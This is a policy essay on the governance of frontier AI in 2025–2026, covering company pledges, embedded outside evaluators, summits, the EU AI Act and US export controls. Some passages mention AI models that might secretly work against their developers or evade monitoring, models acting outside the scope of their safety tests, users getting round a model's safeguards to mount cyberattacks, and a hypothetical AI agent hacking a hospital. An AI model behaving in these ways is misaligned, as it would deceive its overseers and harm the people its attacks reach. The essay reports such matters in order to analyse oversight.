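Other chief executives replied quickly and briefly. Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The second and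 third steps depended most on his government.

### The White House accord

Trump did accept a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have. The company monitors what its models can do and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

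The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They took on no new legal duties, though Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

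The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, although a company could probably satisfy it with an auditor who visits a few times a year. The accord includes little of his second step except the regular meetings, since the companies accepted no limit on the speed of progress. It also has no equivalent of the promise they made in Seoul to stop if no safeguard could keep a risk tolerable. The companies promised to fix the problems they find, but did not say what they would do about a problem they cannot fix.

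Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris Call six weeks later. The White House asked less of them than Macron did and has far more power over them.

### One promise at two companies

Access for outside evaluators is the best test so far of whether the companies keep their promises, because Amodei and Altman made nearly the same promise to give it on the same day.

Anthropic started to keep its promise on 15 October, when it gave a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer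 data and details of how the models are built.

In November METR reported that AI was nearly doubling the speed at which Anthropic improved its models. People outside the company could hardly have established this. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report prompted calls for new regulation.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task. The table draws on the organisations' own announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

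| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and how well its monitoring works | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
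| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

The organisations are serious and their questions are useful, but they have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

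The rules also restrict what Apollo can publish. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo's team that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

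OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's earlier pledge. He is right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have employee-level access in any ordinary sense. Altman had not kept his promise by early December, though he may still do so in a later phase.

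### Should the companies lead?

The best argument for leadership by companies is that they know the most. They have the unreleased models, the training records and the people who understand them, so governments need their help to write good rules. Even the independent finding about Anthropic's speed depended on information from inside Anthropic.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The evaluators are some evidence for his theory, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within hours though no law required it. However, OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise much more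 fully than its practice.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Amodei admits the tension between his method, which works best for a company in the lead, and the fact that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

#### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, two months after the first essay, and some readers saw the essay as marketing. A reputation for caution may well have helped the sale. But Anthropic also slowed its own work. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That figure comes from the company and does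 not show how serious the issues were.

Amodei's figures make it possible to judge another of these sacrifices. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter wait hopelessly inadequate, even if AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level once rapid self-improvement begins. On that assumption, the total waiting time would be:

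- 6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's rule;
- 6 × 60 = 360 days to 6 × 90 = 540 days under Amodei's recommendation.

The recommended wait would therefore total 12 to 18 months, toward the shorter end of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Anthropic's own rule provides for less than three months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

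Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and says Anthropic may extend them. He probably has commercial reasons for starting with such a short wait, since competitors have not promised to wait at all. That fits the charge of self-interest, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down would do the same. Either way, the remedy is a rule that covers every developer. Amodei now proposes such a law, with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole.

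#### The missing mandate

A company could be sincere and still have no authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Amodei himself wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but consulting them does not give people in Kenya or Barbados a way to refuse a risk that a company in California considers acceptable.

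Outside evaluators do not solve this problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team began work. METR's freedom to publish answers part of the argument, because Anthropic would lose public trust if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. The point about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

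In the week OpenAI announced its four assessors, California sued the company, and the attorney general accused it of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whatever the merits of the case, a court can order OpenAI to produce documents, which none of the assessors can do.

### The campaigners

Many campaigners think that even a legally binding version of Amodei's plan would be too weak. Häggström compares it to slowing down instead of stopping when driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, had replied to an earlier Amodei essay that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. He is right about loss of control, which can happen before release.

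Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 put similar demands to governments:

- In September, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.
- In October the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio signed. The signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

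Governments have not agreed on any such lines, with less than a month left before the first appeal's deadline. The second appeal has no deadline, but to act on it, a government would need to define superintelligence before anyone has built it and decide who judges whether scientists agree.

Amodei opposes stopping because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The last objection is strong against an American decision to stop alone, but much weaker against a global ban, which would require China's agreement and a way for inspectors to check compliance. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the campaigners believe, both governments might prefer such a ban to a race, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues. They would still need good enough inspections, which depend on access to each other's data centres that neither the scientists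 nor the campaigners can provide.

Campaigners and researchers also organise meetings alongside the official summits. AI Safety Connect brings together policymakers, companies and academics twice a year, at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Such meetings matter more when the hosts keep civil society out of the main discussions, as critics say happened in New Delhi. Stuart Russell spoke there on 20 February about keeping AI systems safe, but by then the declaration's wording had been almost final for at least ten days. Campaigners who want the Geneva declaration to cover loss of control will have to persuade the Swiss drafters well before the summit opens in June 2027.

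## Is there a vacuum of leadership?

The table applies the five questions about leadership to each format.

| Format | Who convened it? | Whose ideas? | Are the US and China both bound? | Can anyone check? | What continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Britain | British officials, scientists, think tanks | Both signed, but it required little | No | The scientific report and testing institutes |
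| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea and Britain | METR, Anthropic, the hosts | No, China signed neither government text | Outsiders can see who published a framework | Company frameworks, later laws |
| Paris, 2025 | France, with India | Mainly France | No, the US did not sign | Almost nothing to check | New bodies, none for frontier risk |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India | Mainly India | Both signed, but it required nothing | Nothing to check | Voluntary projects |
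| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, with the UAE | Not settled | Not known | Not known | A 2028 summit in the UAE |
| UN Dialogue and panel | General Assembly | UN advisers, the panel's scientists | No | No | One more session, and a panel with a three-year mandate |
| Bridgetown, 2026 | The UN and Barbados | Mainly Guterres | No | Oversight proposed | A request for a framework |
| WAICO | China | China | China only | No known mechanism | A Council and Secretariat |
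| US–China talks | The two governments | Their officials | Agreed in principle, nothing binding | Partly, for incidents | A planned alert channel |
| G7 code | Japan | Largely the Biden White House | US only, voluntary | Companies report on themselves | The OECD reporting scheme |
| Safety institutes' network | United States | Government testers | US only, voluntary | Members can repeat tests | Joint testing |
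| Pax Silica | United States | US State Department | US only, voluntary | Not a safety scheme | Supply chain projects |
| Paris Call, 2026 | France | France, other signatories | No | Promised, but not explained | Planned incident alerts |
| Scientists' dialogues | Senior scientists | The same scientists | No governments take part | No | No known meeting since July 2025 |
| White House accord | United States | The White House and companies | US companies only, voluntary | Outside auditors, not yet in place | Regular company meetings |

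People who disagree about whether there is a leadership vacuum are often looking at different columns of the table. Nearly every row has a convener and a source of ideas. But the United States and China accepted the same text or plan in only three rows (Bletchley Park, New Delhi and their own talks), and none of these has led either government to hold back a model.

### The void left by the United States

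Samm Sacks of New America told Ruwitch in July 2026 that the United States had "created a void in global leadership". She meant that Washington had stopped working closely with its allies and had also stopped trying to work out how to govern a technology that nobody yet understands.

Soon after the Paris summit, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, spoke on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* of a "scary vacuum" (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025). She was most struck that nobody from the US AI Safety Institute had come to Paris. The institute's scientists knew enough to question the companies, and they had brought the other safety institutes together. She expected those institutes to carry on without the US institute, which would leave Americans with less influence over the tests their own companies might face.

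This argument is serious because no other country could easily replace the United States. France can host a meeting about American models, but it cannot order an American company to let anyone examine a model before release.

Givens herself gave much of the evidence against a general vacuum of leadership. During the Paris summit, the OECD launched its scheme for reporting on the G7 code, and Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. A new association brought together researchers on AI safety and AI ethics, two groups that have often disagreed. Her remark that the conversation "just goes on without us" describes an American absence, not an absence of leadership everywhere.

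The United States has also become more active since then. The safety institute survived under a new name, with agreements covering more companies, and the White House has begun to examine some models before release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls a month later. These deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check than it was in September.

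But all of this is domestic. Other governments have no say in choosing the auditors and no right to see their findings. Samm Sacks and Givens are therefore still right that the United States has largely stopped organising safety work with other countries, even though it is doing more at home.

### Is China filling it?

China's government presents itself as the replacement. In Paris, Givens was surprised to hear a Chinese vice premier talk about ethical AI and responsible deployment much as American officials used to. By July 2026, China also led an organisation where governments could discuss the rules for AI. According to Ruwitch, Samm Sacks thinks China is competing for influence rather than over who has the best technology. If she is right, China can lead without the best models, as long as other governments use Chinese models and discuss the rules in its organisation.

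Tanner and colleagues report that experts at the Brookings discussion in July were less impressed, calling WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The experts also said it had few African participants, but ten of the first 29 signatories were African. Their main point still holds, because the members have not promised to test or withhold any model.

Participants thought China had done more for developing countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They also noticed that Chinese companies, under commercial pressure, were becoming less consistently open and releasing some models in stages. That would weaken China's offer to poorer countries. It could also make Chinese models safer, because a company that releases a model in stages may find a dangerous capability before everyone can download the model.

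The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after seeing evidence of AI that matches humans across most tasks, or whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds. Incidents involving Chinese models may also influence them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests this year, so Beijing can no longer treat such incidents as an American problem.

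For now, China has filled part of the void on access to AI and very little of it on safety.

### Too many forums

Raluca Csernatoni of the Carnegie Endowment sees a different problem, a governance arms race in which governments and organisations compete to shape the rules and keep adding initiatives.

The summer of 2026 fits her description. Between 15 June and 25 July, officials could attend the G7 summit, the Pax Silica summit, the UN Dialogue, two other UN technology events in Geneva in the same week, the World AI Conference and APEC's digital meetings. A large company can send people to all of them, while a small country with two or three AI specialists has to choose. Governments and companies can also choose to sign only the least demanding texts. Google and Meta, for instance, signed the White House accord but not the stricter Paris Call. Several participants at Brookings feared that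 WAICO and Pax Silica would together push countries into two camps.

Closing most of these forums would not help much, though, because few of them do the same job. Pax Silica deals with chip supplies, for example, and the UN panel with evidence. If governments merged them all into one organisation, the United States would still object to global rules, and willing countries would have no other forum. Having several forums has already protected some work. After France dropped the plan for shared thresholds, American states and the EU still made safety frameworks a legal requirement.

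Csernatoni's complaint is strongest for incident reporting. Suppose an AI agent built in California hacks into a hospital's computers in Toronto. The developer may have to report it under Californian law, and Canada has promised under the Paris Call to share information about serious incidents. The UN wants a common framework, and the US and China are discussing their own threshold. If each uses a different definition, the same attack could be a serious incident in one place and go unrecorded in another. Nobody could then tell whether such attacks were becoming more common.

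### Many centres and one coordinator

That problem can be remedied without a single leader. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues, and there are efforts to get more organisations to use the OECD's existing classification. This is how the UN would act as a conductor in practice, as some argue it should. Each body would keep its own task, and somebody would make sure that their definitions, timetables and evidence fit together.

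I find this more persuasive than a plan for one world authority because it uses institutions that exist. A failure would also do less damage, since the testers and the UN panel can carry on if the G7 loses interest in AI safety.

But a coordinator can only align actions that governments are willing to take. The participants at Brookings expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models or reports of AI risks to the financial system. Better coordination would improve tests and warnings but would not limit frontier development, because neither power has accepted a limit.

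The UN is also a somewhat shaky choice of coordinator at the moment, because its Dialogue has one session left and Guterres is about to leave office.

### Could middle powers lead together?

India made the case for middle powers in New Delhi, and Macron made a similar case with the Paris Call. Middle powers have hosted every summit in the series. Together they have large markets, good scientists and several respected testing institutes, and they can act without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

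In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Courtney Lang of ITI, an American technology trade association, said she no longer expected rules that every country would accept, because governments were taking more national approaches. She also thought countries such as India would help write the rules, alongside the United States, the EU and China. If universal rules are not achievable, an agreement among willing countries may be the best alternative.

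However, most middle powers rely on American models, chips or both, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off their access to a leading model within hours. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica countries have since sought reassurance that this will not happen to them again. A government asking the US government for continued access is in a poor position to threaten to close its market to American companies.

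Middle powers can still agree on tests, share warnings and refuse to buy models for their own hospitals and ministries without adequate evidence of safety. But they cannot make the United States or China slow down, and they would struggle to keep a common position if Washington offered each of them a separate deal.

### The case against global leadership

Unlike everyone discussed so far, President Trump does not think more global leadership would be good. He called the proposals for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to an opinion article in Mint, and has warned that regulation would help China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, is also wary of regulation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump dropped an earlier and broader version of his June order on AI hours before he was due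 to sign it, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns.

Their side has a better argument than its slogans suggest. An agreement can be worse than no agreement if one party is much easier to check than the other. Take the game between states A and B again, with invented odds. American courts, journalists and employees would expose 80% of American attempts to cheat in time, but inspectors would catch only 20% of Chinese attempts. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to each side, and cheating is worth

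- 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the United States, which therefore keeps its word;
- 4 − 3 × 0.2 = 3.4 for China, which therefore cheats.

The United States then gets 0 if the cheating goes unnoticed and 1 if inspectors catch it and both sides race, for an average of 0.2. Without an agreement, both sides would have raced and the United States would have got 1.

This is a good reason to refuse an agreement without inspections, but not to refuse to negotiate one that includes them, because cheating stops being worthwhile for China once inspectors would catch more than a third of its attempts. A government that took the argument seriously would fund verification. The argument also doesn't apply to incident alerts or shared testing methods, since neither requires a country to fall behind.

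Trump's own diplomacy is also inconsistent with it. His Treasury secretary presented the Shenzhen understanding on military AI as a major achievement, though neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance.

A second objection, which Vance also raised in Paris, is that safety rules protect big companies. According to Mint, analysts at PitchBook, a financial data firm, call the leading companies' safety appeals "tactical market strategies" and argue that audits could shut out start-ups with open-weight models. A rule that covers only the most capable models would largely avoid this problem.

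Trump's position is strongest as an objection to giving an international body control. But it doesn't follow that governments should leave frontier models alone, and in practice his own government has not done so.

### Europe's AI Act beyond Europe

A state can also lead by regulating its own market, if foreign companies then change what they do everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" because the EU's rules on chemicals and privacy have worked this way. Nema Milaninia, a lawyer on the same podcast as Givens, expected a similar effect for AI. He pointed out that most AI companies operate internationally, so European rules would still apply to them when Washington stepped back.

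The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which for any leading developer is far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

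Some of these duties help people outside Europe more than others. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if European law makes it test whether that model can help with biological weapons, the results apply equally to the version it sells in Kenya. Better protection against theft also benefits everyone. But a developer can turn on a filter that blocks dangerous answers only for European users, and it can write separate documents for regulators, as Anthropic does with its compliance framework.

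The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from tests of unreleased models. European regulators may be able to ask about such tests if the developer already sells other models in Europe, but the exemption leaves their authority to do so open to legal dispute.

#### The delays of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned, according to Tanner and colleagues.

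The postponement matters less for frontier safety than it may seem, because it covers high-risk systems, which are used for purposes such as hiring, credit and education, where the main dangers are unfair or mistaken decisions. The duties on general-purpose models are in a different part of the Act and have applied since August 2025. The EU also had a practical reason to wait. European standards bodies approved the first technical standard for the Act only that summer, so companies would have had little guidance on how to comply.

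The political effect is probably larger. At the Paris summit, Givens heard Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promise to cut red tape in the same month that the Act's first rules took effect. A company deciding whether to adopt European standards worldwide has to guess whether Europe will keep them, and each delay gives it more reason to do the minimum.

Even so, the Act shapes conduct abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice and must supply a safety framework to European officials. No summit has obtained a commitment from them that a regulator can enforce. The Act's influence on Chinese developers is harder to see, especially on those that publish open weights and earn little in Europe, because fines are difficult to collect from them.

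### Executive Order 14409

The American case is stranger. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
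2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing the models during the 30 days. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, warns that a developer could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

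On paper, then, the order asks less of companies than Joe Biden's order of 2023, which required some of them to report their test results. What happened next was much less voluntary:

- **12 June:** the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.
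- **26 June:** the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. On the same day OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- **30 June:** the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models.
- **8 July:** Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release, but this cooperation did not protect the company.

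#### Licensing in all but name?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. No single step amounts to licensing, he says, but together they do, because a developer who has watched what happened to Anthropic will not refuse a request. Conner's think tank is close to the Democratic Party and he distrusts Trump's motives. But HSF Kramer, which has no quarrel with Trump, also finds that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a company to stay out of the voluntary scheme.

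Conner's description seems more accurate than "voluntary", though two models are a small sample and OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and let courts review the decision.

Whatever one calls the system, it delayed two frontier models within a month. None of the summit declarations has delayed any.

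The episode also gives a rough idea of how much a delay for safety could shorten the American lead in AI. Mint cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, only 4.4 months behind the best closed American ones. The controls lasted 18 days, or about 13% of that lead. The real loss was probably smaller, since Anthropic could keep working on its next models. It is hard to argue from this that a short delay for safety would let China overtake the United States.

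#### What foreigners can learn from it

The controls affected people abroad. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access. Businesses outside the United States now have to plan for losing access to a model overnight. Participants at Brookings said several firms were combining American models with Chinese ones, or turning to Chinese ones where American models were less accessible or affordable. If the Chinese models have weaker safeguards, American controls could leave foreign users less safe.

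The order has not changed how foreign developers behave. A Chinese or French company does not need to show its model to the National Security Agency, and it could not copy the American standard because the test is classified. The government finalised the rest of the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

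Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. This could matter a great deal to Britain, whose institute depends on American developers for early access. If the order restricts sharing, it would damage one of the few things the summit series built.

The European rules are public, so other countries can copy them, but Brussels has been reluctant to press them. The American government, by contrast, acted fast and forcefully, but under rules that nobody else can read. Trump's order states the aim of "global AI dominance", and structural power of this kind may achieve that, but it does not give other countries a standard to adopt or a reason to trust one.

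### Three meanings of "vacuum"

People who speak of a leadership vacuum may mean that nobody brings governments together, that nobody has worked out what governments should do, or that nobody can bind the two leading powers. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

Britain, South Korea, France, India, Barbados, China, Japan and the United States have all hosted or founded something in the table, and the UN has brought together more than 160 countries, so there is clearly no lack of conveners. Some of them followed up poorly, but that is a separate problem.

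The claim about ideas is mostly false too. Scientists have proposed red lines, companies have written safety frameworks, and legislators have turned parts of those frameworks into law. Guterres, Amodei and the signatories of the Paris Call have asked for many of the same things, including independent tests and incident reports. But governments have never agreed on the shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, and researchers do not yet know how to combine verification methods without creating new weaknesses. More work could fill both gaps, but neither is the reason governments have not acted on the ideas they already have.

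The evidence does support the third claim, at least as a description of what has happened so far. No agreement requires both the United States and China to hold back a dangerous model, and no outsider can impose such an agreement. Each can veto a Security Council resolution, and neither needs access to a middle power's market badly enough to accept a limit on its most important technology.

"Nobody can" is slightly too strong, because the United States and China could bind each other. Both have the power to enforce a limit at home. The United States got two models switched off in an afternoon, and China already makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space"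 by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, which they have since roughly done.

Kindleberger described the United States in the Great Depression as able to act but unwilling. On limits to frontier AI, that description now fits two countries, and each can point to the other as its reason for waiting. They have no way to check on each other, and so far they don't fear going without one enough to build it.
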